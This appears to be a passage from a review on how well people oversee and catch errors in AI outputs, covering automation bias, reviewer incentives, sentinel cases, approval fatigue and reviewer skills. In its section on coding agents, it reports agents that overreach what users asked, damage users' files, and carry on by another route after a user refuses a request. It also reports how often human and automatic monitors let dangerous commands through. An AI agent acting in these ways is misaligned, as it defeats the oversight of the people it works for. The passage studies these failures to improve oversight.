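Three interactive displays helped students find errors. They put the problem and a summary of its numbers next to the solution, gave each quantity its own colour, and let students step through the reasoning. With these displays, students found the exact step containing the error 79% to 85% of the time, doing best with a diagram of linked steps, but they were not significantly faster. Each student saw only one correct solution, so the experiment provides little evidence about false alarms. The students may also have expected errors in nearly every solution,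 which is unusual for a reviewer.

Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, measured both kinds of mistake. They had GPT-5 solve problems in six formats and planted a single error in some of the solutions, either a miscalculation or a premise that contradicted the text. Fifty participants tried to find the faulty step, then chose their favourite format.

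| Format | Errors located | False alarms on correct solutions | Chosen as favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain step-by-step text | 95.5% | 7.7% | 22% |
| Subproblems solved in order | 90.5% | 20.8% | 22% |
| Several solutions, with the majority answer shown | 73.2% | 12.5% | 0% |
| Direct answer | 60.0% | 12.5% | 6% |
| Plan, then its execution | 57.1% | 19.2% | 26% |
| General template, then its application | 52.2% | 17.4% | 14% |

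The most popular format, a plan followed by its execution, was among the worst for checking. Participants missed more errors and raised more false alarms with it than with plain text, so they were worse at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, not just more or less suspicious. When solutions were divided into subproblems, participants located almost as many errors as with plain text but objected to correct solutions nearly three times as often.

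Plain text ranked last in the experiment by Zhou and colleagues but first in the one by Lim and colleagues. This is probably because Zhou's displays kept the solution the same and placed the facts beside it, whereas Lim's formats changed the solution by adding plans and templates, which a reader must also check. If so, having the facts at hand helps reviewers, and a tidier explanation does not replace them.

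The 95.5% figure is probably too high for ordinary use. The solutions averaged only about four steps. Each participant also checked a single problem in all six formats, some with a planted error and some without, so they could notice that one version gave a different number from the others.

Real reasoning can be far longer. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) describes a participant who examined a 97-step solution. The model had made a mistake in borrowing, the step in subtraction where one column takes ten from the next. Much later, this produced a digit with the value 10, which is impossible. She traced it back to the mistake with a tool that marked the later steps affected by the error.

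### Errors without a visible sign

An impossible digit is a visible sign of error, but many errors leave no such sign in the text. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds in *Critical or Compliant?*. They showed each of 800 online workers a picture, a short description of a social situation, and one AI explanation of whether the behaviour in it was acceptable. Some explanations were sound. In the others, the researchers had planted a contradiction or an invented detail, or left out something the reasoning needed. Each worker then answered whether the explanation contained a factual or logical error.

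Workers flagged 69% of the explanations with a contradiction, 66% of those with an invented detail and 39% of those with an omission. They also flagged 15.5% of the sound explanations. These rates give a d′ of about 1.5 for contradictions, 1.4 for inventions and 0.75 for omissions. A reader can compare a contradiction or an invented detail with another sentence or with the picture, but an omission leaves no text to compare.

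Some of the missed omissions may not have been failures. Park and colleagues point out that readers may have considered the missing step too obvious to mention, as people do in conversation. But readers who missed an error trusted the AI about as much as readers of sound reasoning did. In 27.5% of the explanations with an omission, the reader both missed it and reported high agreement or trust, roughly twice the share for the other two kinds of error. Omissions were the errors people were worst at finding, and they were also the most common flaw when Park and colleagues examined the unaltered reasoning of six AI models.

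Workers were also less likely to flag explanations that sounded confident. They flagged 40.5% of those that used words like "clearly", compared with 50% of those that used words like "perhaps". Their agreement with the verdict hardly changed, which suggests that a confident tone made them less inclined to look for faults without making the conclusion more convincing.

Replacing the reader with an AI doesn't remove the difficulty. Park and colleagues gave the same explanations to six models, which detected 70% to 94% of the contradictions but only 30% to 68% of the omissions. The instructions made a large difference. When asked in general terms whether there was an error, one model found 31% of the omissions. When given a list of possible kinds of error, it found 79% and objected to sound reasoning no more often than before, so it had become better at telling flawed reasoning from sound reasoning.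 When told to look for omissions in particular, it found 90% but objected to half of the sound explanations, so it was mostly just objecting more often.

People also seem to do better with a list of what to look for. *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers* describes a test with reports of 119 medical trials. Junior researchers who had never reviewed such a report took a short training module, then used an online checklist to judge whether nine essential items were properly reported. They judged 6.39 of the nine correctly on average, against 5.03 for the journals' usual peer review. With the checklist, a beginner knows what the text should contain, which a reader of a smooth but incomplete explanation does not.

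Reviewers can therefore find errors that contradict something in front of them, such as a wrong sum beside the right numbers or a claim that conflicts with an earlier one, though they still miss many of them. They tend to miss plausible errors that contradict nothing they can see. The aquarium price was one of these, since an estimated youth price looks just like a real one. The refusal in the benefits example, which left out the refugee half of the rule, would be another.

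Experiments probably overstate how well reviewers find errors in reasoning. Researchers have to be able to verify the errors they plant, and several of these studies deliberately placed one clear error at a known step. When an AI is trying to get the answer right, its mistakes are steps that seemed right to it, and they may well seem right to the reviewer too.

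## Why reviewers accept errors they could have caught

The third premise is that people act on the errors they find. A reviewer who approves a wrong decision may have read it and believed it was right, or may have suspected it was wrong and still not overruled the AI. More knowledge and better displays help people see errors, but they do little for a reviewer who already sees the problem and approves the decision anyway.

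In the heart-sound trial, at least some physicians failed to overrule the AI, giving up a correct answer for its wrong one. Reviewers may also approve without looking at all, probably because of their workload and pay. The approval record looks the same in both cases.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation instead of looking for evidence oneself. It takes two forms. A radiologist may accept an AI's wrong suggestion that a harmless shadow is a tumour, or may overlook a real tumour because the AI did not flag it. The second mistake is harder to guard against because the screen shows no recommendation to disagree with.

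In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues demonstrated automation bias in radiologists who read mammograms with AI suggestions. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviewed this and related experiments and found that readers' accuracy fell sharply both when the AI's suggestions were wrong and when the AI missed a cancer.

Automation bias doesn't mean that patients are worse off with AI, because AI that misleads radiologists on some images can still help them overall if it is right often enough. Sánchez also describes a Swedish screening trial with over 100,000 women, in which radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading.

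### A wrong mark from a colleague or an AI

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) describes an experiment in which 1,339 Greek teachers reviewed marks with errors that were almost impossible to overlook. Each teacher saw a student's exercise with five answers, a list stating which answers were right, and a proposed mark of 5 out of 10. Some teachers saw four right answers, so the fair mark was 8, and others saw one, so the fair mark was 2. The researchers told half of the teachers that a colleague had given the 5 and the other half that an AI had. Each teacher then entered the mark they thought the exercise deserved.

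If every teacher had kept the 5, the average error would have been three points. These are the errors that remained:

| Fair mark | Error left when a colleague gave the 5 | Error left when an AI gave the 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.38 points | 1.58 points |
| 2 | 1.93 points | 1.81 points |

In these raw averages, the teachers left 14% more error under the AI label where 8 was fair. After the researchers adjusted for the teachers' subject, county, age, experience and other characteristics, the difference was 0.30 points, or 22%. Where 2 was fair, the researchers detected no effect of the label, but their estimate was too imprecise to rule out a sizeable one.

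The AI label made the teachers' corrections worse, but most of the error they left had nothing to do with AI. Even when the 5 came from a colleague, teachers who should have given an 8 left almost half of the error uncorrected. Some of this may be honest disagreement about marking, for example if a teacher gives credit for effort. Still, a mark already written down seems to pull the reviewer's own mark towards it, whoever wrote it.

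It is less clear why a strict AI was more persuasive than a strict colleague. Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers took the AI's strictness as a sign of competence. The evidence for this is weak, because teachers rated the grader's ability only after entering their own mark, and they rated the AI's ability below the colleague's in both versions. The effect was clearest among teachers who were under 51, held a postgraduate degree or felt confident with technology. These group differences are uncertain, but they don't support the idea that people who are comfortable with technology make better reviewers.

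The teachers marked one exercise each in an online survey, and no real student's grade depended on it. Participants may agree with an AI more readily when a wrong answer has no consequences. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* raises this concern about laboratory experiments in general. That paper describes people who compared faces with an AI's help and did much worse when the AI was wrong.

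### Physicians and a meaningless label

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether physicians would discover from experience that an AI was wrong. In the first experiment, 105 physicians treated 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as barely sensitive. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and then learned whether the patient had recovered.

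The labels were meaningless, since 70% of patients in both groups recovered with the drug and 20% without it. Yet the physicians gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and only 56% of the others. The average physician therefore withheld an effective drug from about ten more patients in the second group than in the first, and about five fewer patients recovered. Afterwards, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 51 for the others, when the correct rating was 50 for both.

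In the second experiment, the drug was useless, since 70% of patients recovered with or without it. Another 118 physicians gave it to 78% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 37% of the others. They rated its effectiveness at 68 and 47 for the two groups, when the correct rating for both was zero.

By following the label, the physicians missed the evidence against it. In the first experiment, the average physician withheld the drug from only about three of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients, too few to learn how such patients fared untreated. Similarly, a benefits clerk who accepts the AI's refusals hears again only from the claimants who appeal. But missing evidence can't fully explain the second experiment, in which the average physician left about 19 "barely sensitive" patients untreated and could have noticed that most of them recovered anyway.

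The physicians knew nothing else about the disease or the patients, and they were not told whether anyone had tested the AI. Vinas and colleagues accept that deferring to the classification may have been reasonable under those conditions, but they think the recovery rates should at least have changed the physicians' ratings. The experiments also had no group that received the same labels from a human. The team had earlier found the same pattern in members of the public without describing the classification as an AI's, so any official-looking label may have a similar effect.

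### Ignoring good advice

People also sometimes give correct AI advice too little weight. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, paid online participants to judge whether statements were true or false, with help from an AI that gave the probability that each statement was true. The probabilities were calibrated, meaning that statements the AI rated 95% likely to be true were true about 95% of the time. When the AI was confident, participants trusted their own judgment too much and were less accurate than the AI alone.

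Agarwal and colleagues found that participants gave too much weight to their own information, which raises the false override rate. Participants gave the AI's information about the right weight, so the study attributed the mistake almost entirely to overconfidence. They also put in less effort when the AI was confident, but this barely reduced their accuracy.

A trial with 50 physicians may show something similar. Some could consult GPT-4 while working through written cases, and the others had only conventional resources. According to Sánchez, the physicians with GPT-4 scored 76%, those without it scored 74%, and GPT-4 alone scored 92%. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* adds that each physician had an hour for up to six cases. The scores don't show whether the physicians with GPT-4 rejected good advice or never got it because they asked the wrong questions.

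One possible explanation for both failures is that people stick to their own view when they have formed one and rely on the AI when they haven't. The fact-checkers and Vinas's physicians fit this explanation. The physicians in the heart-sound trial don't, because they formed their own view and some then gave it up. An organisation has to find out which mistake its reviewers make before trying to correct it. Telling them all to be more sceptical of the AI would help those who defer too much and make the overconfident ones worse.

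### When errors are rare, checking seldom pays

A reviewer also needs a reason to look for errors. American Banker's *Another potential AI problem* describes a survey of 230 US bank professionals about the human factors that threaten AI safety in their organisations. Automation bias ranked first, at 34%, and misaligned incentives second, at 27%. Patrick Hall of George Washington University told the newspaper that "our brains just aren't good at finding a one-in-a-million error".

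Even a reviewer with perfect concentration may decide that checking isn't worth the trouble. Suppose a careful check takes effort that the reviewer values at one euro and catches half of the errors, and the employer pays a reward for each correct output. A check changes the result only if the AI was wrong and the reviewer notices. At an error rate of 10%, this happens in one check out of 20, so the reward must be at least 20 euros to make checking worthwhile. At 1%, it happens in one check out of 200, so the reward must be at least 200 euros. In general, the reward must be at least c/(pq), where c is the cost of a check, p the error rate and q the catch rate.

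For 1,000 outputs, the sums look like this:

| | Error rate 10% | Error rate 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Reward needed per correct output | €20 | €200 |
| Correct outputs without checking | 900 | 990 |
| Correct outputs with checking | 950 | 995 |
| Total rewards with checking | €19,000 | €199,000 |
| Errors that checking prevents | 50 | 5 |

At the 1% error rate, a reviewer who approved everything unread would still collect €198,000 because the AI is usually right. Checking would add only €1,000.

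The payment needed to keep a person checking an AI's work rises in inverse proportion to the AI's error rate, which Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School call the human-AI contracting paradox. According to Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a rational manager may therefore delay adopting a better AI, accept its occasional failures without review, or even prefer a less reliable system because it keeps people attentive.

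Yin, Su and Li (2026) proved two more general results in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, both for a reviewer who cares only about the average payoff. If pay rises linearly with the number of correct outputs, the expected payment must be at least C/p, where p is the error rate and C is a constant that depends on the effort the employer wants. This covers rewards for every output and rewards that depend on random spot checks. For any payment rule based only on accuracy, including bonuses for a good overall score, the expected payment must be at least C·log(1/p). This bound grows much more slowly, but it still has no limit as the error rate approaches zero.

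The proof of the second theorem requires a single payment rule to work at every error rate. An employer who knows the error rate can do better with a rule designed for that rate, such as a bonus paid only if all 100 outputs in a batch are correct. At an error rate of 1%, checking raises the chance of a fully correct batch from 37% to 61%, so a bonus of about 420 euros makes 100 euros' worth of checking worthwhile for the reviewer. That comes to roughly 2.50 euros per output, far below the 199 euros in the example above. But the employer then has to find out whether all 100 outputs were correct, which is what it hired the reviewer to do.

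Reviewers in the model care only about money and effort, whereas a doctor usually also cares about the patient. In the model, payments also can't fall below zero, so the employer can't fine a reviewer for a missed error. But the basic problem doesn't depend on money. A conscientious reviewer on a fixed salary also sees hundreds of checks in a row find nothing while other work is waiting.

### Sentinel cases

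Yin and colleagues propose paying reviewers a bonus for each planted error they correct. In these "sentinel cases", the employer knows the right answer and shows the reviewer a wrong AI output. Reviewers know that such cases exist but not which ones they are.

Suppose 5% of cases are sentinels and a check still costs one euro and finds half of the errors. A check then earns the bonus one time in 40, so a bonus of 40 euros makes checking worthwhile. Over 1,000 outputs, the reviewer corrects about 25 of the 50 sentinels and earns €1,000, which covers the effort. The AI's real error rate does not enter the calculation, so the bonus stays at 40 euros whether the AI errs 10% of the time or 1%. Yin and colleagues prove this more generally. For a reviewer who cares only about the average payoff, the best level of effort e satisfies

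ρ · b · q′(e) = c′(e)

where ρ is the share of sentinels, b is the bonus, q′(e) is how much a little more effort raises the catch rate, and c′(e) is the cost of that effort. The error rate p does not appear.

Sentinels make checking affordable, but they don't make real errors more common. In the example, if 10% of the other 950 outputs contain real errors, the reviewer catches about 47 of the 95, at about 21 euros each in bonuses. At 1%, the reviewer catches about five, at about 210 euros each. Whether the bonuses are worth paying depends on how much harm an error does. The employer also has to create the sentinels and stop the 25 or so that the reviewer misses from taking effect.

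The scheme works only if reviewers can't recognise sentinels without checking them. Otherwise they will check the sentinels and approve the rest unread. Yin and colleagues suggest using real mistakes the AI made in the past. These look natural, but they are in limited supply, and if a newer model fails in different ways, reviewers will be practising on errors that no longer occur. An employer can also alter correct outputs, which is easier to do on a large scale, but reviewers may recognise clumsy alterations.

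So far, the evidence for the remedy is theoretical. Yin and colleagues tested it on survey and protein data but simulated the reviewers, assuming that they respond to bonuses as the model predicts. A consultant quoted in American Banker also recommends planting errors and sharing the results anonymously with the team. Even without bonuses, planted errors let an employer estimate what share of errors reviewers catch.

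### Volume and approval fatigue

Under time pressure, each check a reviewer makes means neglecting something else. The benefits clerk with 500 decisions a day would need about ten minutes to read a file properly. In an eight-hour day, the clerk could read 48 files and would have to approve the other 452 decisions unread. If the clerk chose the 48 that the AI had marked as doubtful, all the errors the AI was confident about would get through. In this case, the workload alone is enough to produce the second form of automation bias.

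People who use AI agents also face many decisions, since a coding agent may ask for permission dozens of times in a session. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests. That rate alone is weak evidence of careless review, since most of the requests are harmless. But users reject 39% of the plans the same agent submits, so they do object when they have something substantial to consider.

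Anthropic also ran a more direct test. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when the command came early in a session, and about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automatic check, a program that reviews each action, blocked 89% of the same commands.

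Anthropic sells the product that this comparison favours, and the testers had nothing of their own to lose in the test environment. The software developer Simon Willison agrees that constant approval requests don't make people safer, but points out that the automatic check still let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

In an independent experiment, automatic review did not beat human review. Ting Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without a software background supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who decided on each action separately let through about 40% of these overreaching actions, while a model reviewing the actions let through about 46%.

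The participants who set general rules in advance did worst and let through about 60%. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each type of action, and in 114 of 140 cases they chose "ask". They then had to decide later, and usually approved. But an approval in this experiment isn't always a mistake, because people may be happy with an action they didn't request. That is less likely to explain approvals of Anthropic's dangerous commands.

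Many permission requests are also hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of requests per session. In 31, even a careful reader could not have told from the request what the command would do to the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains.

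Refusing can also seem pointless. A software practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) refused several of an agent's requests, but the agent carried on by another route, and the interviewee could not tell whether it still respected the limit. A person in this position has lost some of the causal power that oversight requires and has less reason to think hard about the next request.

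### Judging first

A common remedy for automation bias is to have reviewers judge a case before they see the AI's answer. This should protect their first impression from the AI's influence, but they can still abandon that impression once they see the answer. In the heart-sound trial, judging first did not help.

Judging before seeing the AI's recommendation worked better in a trial with student teachers. In *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, Dong Yan (2026) randomly assigned 240 of them to judge first, to see the AI's recommendation first, or to work without AI. In each of 12 classroom scenarios, they chose a teaching plan and a reason for it. One scenario described a quiet student who took notes and finished the work. The misleading recommendation was to call on students at random, because the student's silence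 supposedly showed a lack of engagement.

Half of the recommendations were good and half were misleading. These are the shares of scenarios in which the student teachers chose both the plan and the reason that a panel of experts had selected:

| | Judged first | Saw the AI first |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading recommendation | 53.5% | 37.3% |
| Good recommendation | 65.2% | 66.2% |

When the AI's advice was misleading, people who judged first did about as well as the group without AI. Judging first seems to have preserved their existing ability, but it didn't improve it. They still copied the misleading recommendation completely in 26% of cases, compared with 47% for those who saw the AI's advice first.

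The two trials differ in several ways that might explain the results, though neither trial tested these explanations. The physicians had heard that the AI was 96% accurate, which may have made them doubt their own ears. The student teachers had to commit to a reason as well as an answer, and a reason may be harder to abandon. The student teachers all came from one Chinese university, and Dong Yan did not preregister the analysis.

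The benefit of judging first also depends on how often the AI is wrong. In the student-teacher trial, judging first gained 16.2 points on misleading advice and lost one point on good advice. On those figures, it would stop helping overall once the AI was wrong less than about 6% of the time. The one-point loss could easily be due to chance, so the true threshold may be much lower or higher, or may not exist. Either way, the gain shrinks as errors become rarer, while the reviewer still has to do the whole task unaided every time, which the clerk with 500 decisions a day has no time to do.

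Judging first therefore makes most sense for a small number of serious decisions, made by people who can do the task without help. If reviewers record an answer before and after seeing the AI's, and the correct answer later becomes known, their employer can also tell whether they were wrong from the start or were right and then switched to the AI's wrong answer.

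## The skills that catching errors takes

Judging first preserves a reviewer's own answer, which helps only if that answer is good. The fourth premise, that people with the necessary skills will be available, depends on what those skills are. Nobody can teach or test "critical thinking", a common suggestion, without knowing what the reviewer is supposed to do. It is easier to start from an error and ask what a person would have to do to catch it.

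### Seven skills and the errors they expose

The benefits office's refusal could contain an invalid step, a false premise, an omission or an invented source, or it could answer the wrong question. Catching all of these errors takes at least seven skills.

| Skill | What the reviewer does | Error it exposes in the support claim |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the subject | Knows the rules and the usual facts well enough to notice a gap | Omission: the rule also covers refugees |
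| Checking whether the conclusion follows | Accepts the stated reasons for the moment and asks whether they settle the matter | Invalid step: 14 months of residence doesn't rule out refugee status |
| Going back to the source | Compares each claim with the original document | False premise (the arrival date) and wrong question (her letter asks for support for her brother) |
| Devising a test | Works out what would come out differently if the AI were wrong, then tries it | Omission: the AI also refuses a made-up claimant who is a refugee |
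| Knowing how AI systems fail | Looks first where errors are common | Invented source: the reviewer searches for Circular 14 before considering its content |
| Judging one's own certainty | Tells firm knowledge from a guess, and looks things up when guessing | Omission: a reviewer who half remembers the rule reads it again |
| Readiness to overrule | Changes the decision despite a confident AI and a long queue | All five, once the reviewer has noticed them |

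Checking the source reveals more than one kind of error, but the reviewer needs time and access to the file. It can also reveal an omission, if the reviewer knows the subject well enough to think of looking up the rule.

Reviewers who know how AI systems fail know where to look for errors. In *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (2026), teaching assistants used AI suggestions when they commented on students' work. They said the AI's mistakes did little harm because the mistakes were predictable and the assistants made up their own minds before consulting the AI. This is their own account, and people usually don't know when they have missed an error.

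Reviewers who know the subject can catch errors that technical checks miss. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes three experiments that a person ran with a team of AI agents. The agents often found problems by reading code and logs, while the person checked whether the results made physical and scientific sense. The person caught another team member's error in 18%, 8% and 18% of all corrections in the three experiments, and almost always left the agents to fix it.

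But people who can do a task don't necessarily know how to oversee an AI doing it. For *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), researchers asked people who knew the subject to oversee an AI that graded tests. Most began by grading every test themselves and comparing marks, so the AI provided only a second opinion. Some groups then proposed checking only the tests where they expected the AI to do badly, such as those with unusual answers or with zero or full marks, and those where a few missing points would make a student fail.

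### Programs that looked fine

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, observed several of these skills at once. They had 36 people who could program in Python complete six short tasks with a coding agent, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent delivered one correct program, one with a defect that failed the automatic checks, and one with a silent defect, which passed the checks but broke one of the requirements. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. The instructions warned them that the checks covered only basic functions.

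Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects that had usable results (39%). In 34 of the 43 misses (79%), the participant rated their confidence in the finished program at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Most participants did check. The records of what they typed, ran and opened show where the attempts ended:

| What the participant did | Silent defects |
|---|---|
| Relied on the automatic checks alone | 6 |
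| Made only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested a particular risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect without recognising it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

In 29 of the 43 misses, the participant never looked for a particular fault. One task shows why general checks weren't enough. The program had to add up a customer's charges, accounting for refunds and cancellations, and the defective version ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not reveal this. Testing a charge of 50 followed by a refund of 50 would, because the program would return 50 instead of zero.

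Successful checkers mostly looked for a requirement nobody had tested yet, made up a case for it, and compared the result with the correct one. One noticed that the supplied example never tested whether the program ignored capitalization, tried it, and saw the program fail. By contrast, another participant copied the instructions to the agent and asked it to handle unusual cases, which left the agent to decide what might go wrong.

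Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks in which they didn't. Some of the extra time must have gone into the repair itself. Participants also spent 62% of their time not typing when they fixed the defect, against 43% when they didn't, and Dissanayake and colleagues suggest they may have been reading and thinking.

Success rose with programming skill. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. But participants rated their own skill, and two of the groups were small. The six beginners fixed about two defects in total and the seven advanced programmers about eight, so a few lucky finds could change this pattern. The defects also varied greatly in difficulty, with participants fixing 75% of the refund defects but only 8% of those in the hardest task.

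Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had succeeded, but they had a better sense of how thoroughly they had checked. Of the sixteen who fixed one silent defect and missed the other, ten said they had checked more thoroughly on the task where they succeeded, and one said the opposite. A reviewer may therefore learn more by asking "did I check this as carefully as I usually do?" than "am I sure?".

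### Using AI well and checking it well

People who are good at using AI know which tasks to give it, how to phrase a request and how to split up a large job. Dissanayake and colleagues found no sign that such people are also better at checking its work. Participants who often handed multi-step tasks to agents were no better at fixing silent defects than those who rarely did.

Other evidence supports this. The Greek teachers who felt most confident with technology seem to have deferred most to the AI's mark. Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* describes a study in which people overestimated how well they had done with ChatGPT's help, and those who knew more about AI overestimated more.

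One likely reason is that daily use gives people plenty of feedback about whether the AI's output is usable and little about whether it is right. A person whose requests keep producing working programs learns to write better requests, but learns nothing from the hidden defects in those programs until somebody finds one.

### Whether expertise protects

Knowledge of the subject looks like better protection than experience with AI, but the results conflict. Experience did not change the findings of the heart-sound trial, though few of its participants were experienced doctors. In the mammogram experiment, experience made a large difference, but only when the AI was wrong. Sánchez gives the share of mammograms that the 27 radiologists rated correctly:

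| Experience of the radiologist | AI suggestion right | AI suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Great | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI was wrong, the most experienced radiologists were right about twice as often as the others, but they still misread more than half of those mammograms. When the AI was right, accuracy differed by less than three percentage points between experience levels. A hospital that judged its radiologists on routine work, where the AI is usually right, would therefore see little reason to pay for experience.

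Two further studies in medical imaging found that people with less training were misled more by wrong advice. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, wrong feedback from an AI lowered the accuracy of radiography students by 9.6 points and that of all participants by 4.8. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports a simulation with 20 doctors training in radiology, in which a higher level of training cut the odds of automation bias by about 90%. The researchers acknowledge that such a large effect in so small a group needs confirmation. The doctors also read written descriptions rather than images.

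How the AI presents its advice may also affect whether people catch its errors. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with members of the public on decisions about tutoring. When the AI gave only a label and the label was wrong, tutors chose wrongly 66% of the time and members of the public 75.5%. When the AI added written reasoning, the two groups did not differ significantly. They did not differ significantly without AI either, so the tutors' advantage apparently lay in resisting a bare label rather than in knowing the answers. The written reasoning may have persuaded tutors to drop their doubts, though the experiment can't confirm this.

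Experts also miss many small errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos after researchers had changed some of the ratings. The experts objected to 44% of the planted errors and to 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 29% of the errors that were off by two points and 55% of those off by four.

These studies suggest that experts catch more errors than non-experts but still fall well short of catching them reliably. None of the studies shows that an organisation that employs experts can stop measuring how many errors they catch.

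### How developers oversee agents at work

Laboratory tasks give people something specific to check. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) asked 17 software developers how they oversee agents in their jobs. All but one used agents several times a week, and 13 had programmed for at least seven years.

They did much of their oversight before the agent started. Some wrote standing instructions or listed things the agent must never delete. Many drafted a plan with the agent, because a misunderstanding is easier to find in a plan than in finished code, and divided the job into pieces small enough to test separately. These habits are part of both using AI and checking it, since errors are easier to find in a well-divided task.

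The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked, probably because the tasks were small and quick. In the interviews they talked most about reviewing the finished result, and how much they read depended on the stakes. One developer approved every line of code that other people's systems relied on, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. Reviewing was slow because they hadn't written the code, and after each correction they felt they had to reread all of it in case the agent had changed something else.

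To cope, they took shortcuts:

- They treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done.
- They treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed summaries, lists of changes and the agent's explanations for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent when they were on unfamiliar ground.

Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary because there is more output than anyone can read, but some are still risky. The silent defects in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues were designed to pass the tests, and people who checked the record of a web-browsing agent often accepted wrong answers because its plan made sense. Trusting the agent with unfamiliar work is also risky, because people then do the least checking in the areas they know least about. One developer, who had released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known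 a month earlier, said of the code, "I reviewed every line and they looked legit."

Relying on tests is easier to defend if a person takes responsibility for them. One developer argued that nobody would need to read the code if people made sure the tests captured everything the designers wanted. Reviewers would then need less skill at reading code and more at working out what could go wrong. That step was missing from 29 of the 43 failures in the silent-defect experiment.

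Twelve of the 17 developers worked at the same large technology company as the researchers, who conducted the interviews in the summer of 2025. Developers with less experience or tighter budgets may work differently. The findings also rely on what developers said they did, and nobody measured how many errors each habit caught.

### What employers ask for

IT Brew's *What makes a good human in the loop?* collects the skills that people who work with AI look for in a reviewer. One executive wanted critical thinking and a sense of where AI tools don't belong. Another wanted people who know the customer, since an AI may place a Nike advertisement in a setting that has nothing to do with sport. Others mentioned estimating how much damage an error could do, understanding the business and the data, and questioning the AI, such as by asking what evidence it has not taken into account. In a survey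 the article cites, 44% of technology leaders ranked "ethical practices" among the top skills for AI jobs.

These lists overlap with the seven skills, and some items are plausible, but they are opinions about what should help. IT Brew gives no evidence that people with these qualities catch more errors. Questioning the AI, for example, could help if the question is specific enough. In the silent-defect experiment, some participants asked the agent to check its own code, which was one of the general checks that seldom exposed anything.

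The same caution applies to training programmes. Business Standard describes organisations that give managers exercises in which the AI deliberately makes a mistake. A loan officer may receive a misleading risk rating, or a personnel manager may receive a biased shortlist. Each must identify the problem, justify the intervention and document the reasoning. Managers practise both noticing an error and overruling it, so the exercises seem better suited to the job than a lecture. But the article reports no results, so it does not show whether participants catch more errors afterwards.

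### Which skills training can improve

Telling people that AI makes mistakes does little by itself. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) randomly assigned pupils in their last years of school either to a control group or to a group that read a text on how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it properly. The pupils then solved mathematical puzzles with recommendations, half of which were wrong. Overall, they adopted 52.1% of the wrong recommendations, and the text did not reduce this share significantly. According to a summary by the University of Warwick, pupils who had read it rejected more of the correct recommendations. In signal detection terms, the text made them more suspicious but no better at telling correct recommendations from wrong ones.

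A workshop with practice did somewhat better. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) studied 116 pupils aged 13 to 15 at a French school, 76 of whom had attended a two-hour workshop. There they predicted whether a request would get a good answer, tried it, judged the result and revised the request. Two days later, all the pupils solved six science problems with a chatbot. The researchers suggested a request to type in for each problem, and half of the suggestions left out something important.

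Pupils from the workshop accepted 51.5% of the incomplete requests, compared with 66.7% in the control group. When they accepted one, they asked a follow-up question 59% of the time, compared with 28%. They also judged the AI's answers more accurately and scored 11.4 out of 20 on the problems, compared with 10.3. They were not significantly better at telling complete requests from incomplete ones, so Clerc and colleagues think the workshop mainly taught pupils to act on doubts they already had. If so, readiness to overrule can be taught, at least for two days.

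This evidence is weaker than that from a randomised trial. The school assigned whole classes according to the timetable, so one group may have been better at science from the start, and 27 pupils who had attended the workshop missed the test. The pupils' answers to questionnaires about AI and their own thinking predicted neither their behaviour nor their scores. Employers may therefore learn little by asking potential reviewers how critically they use AI.

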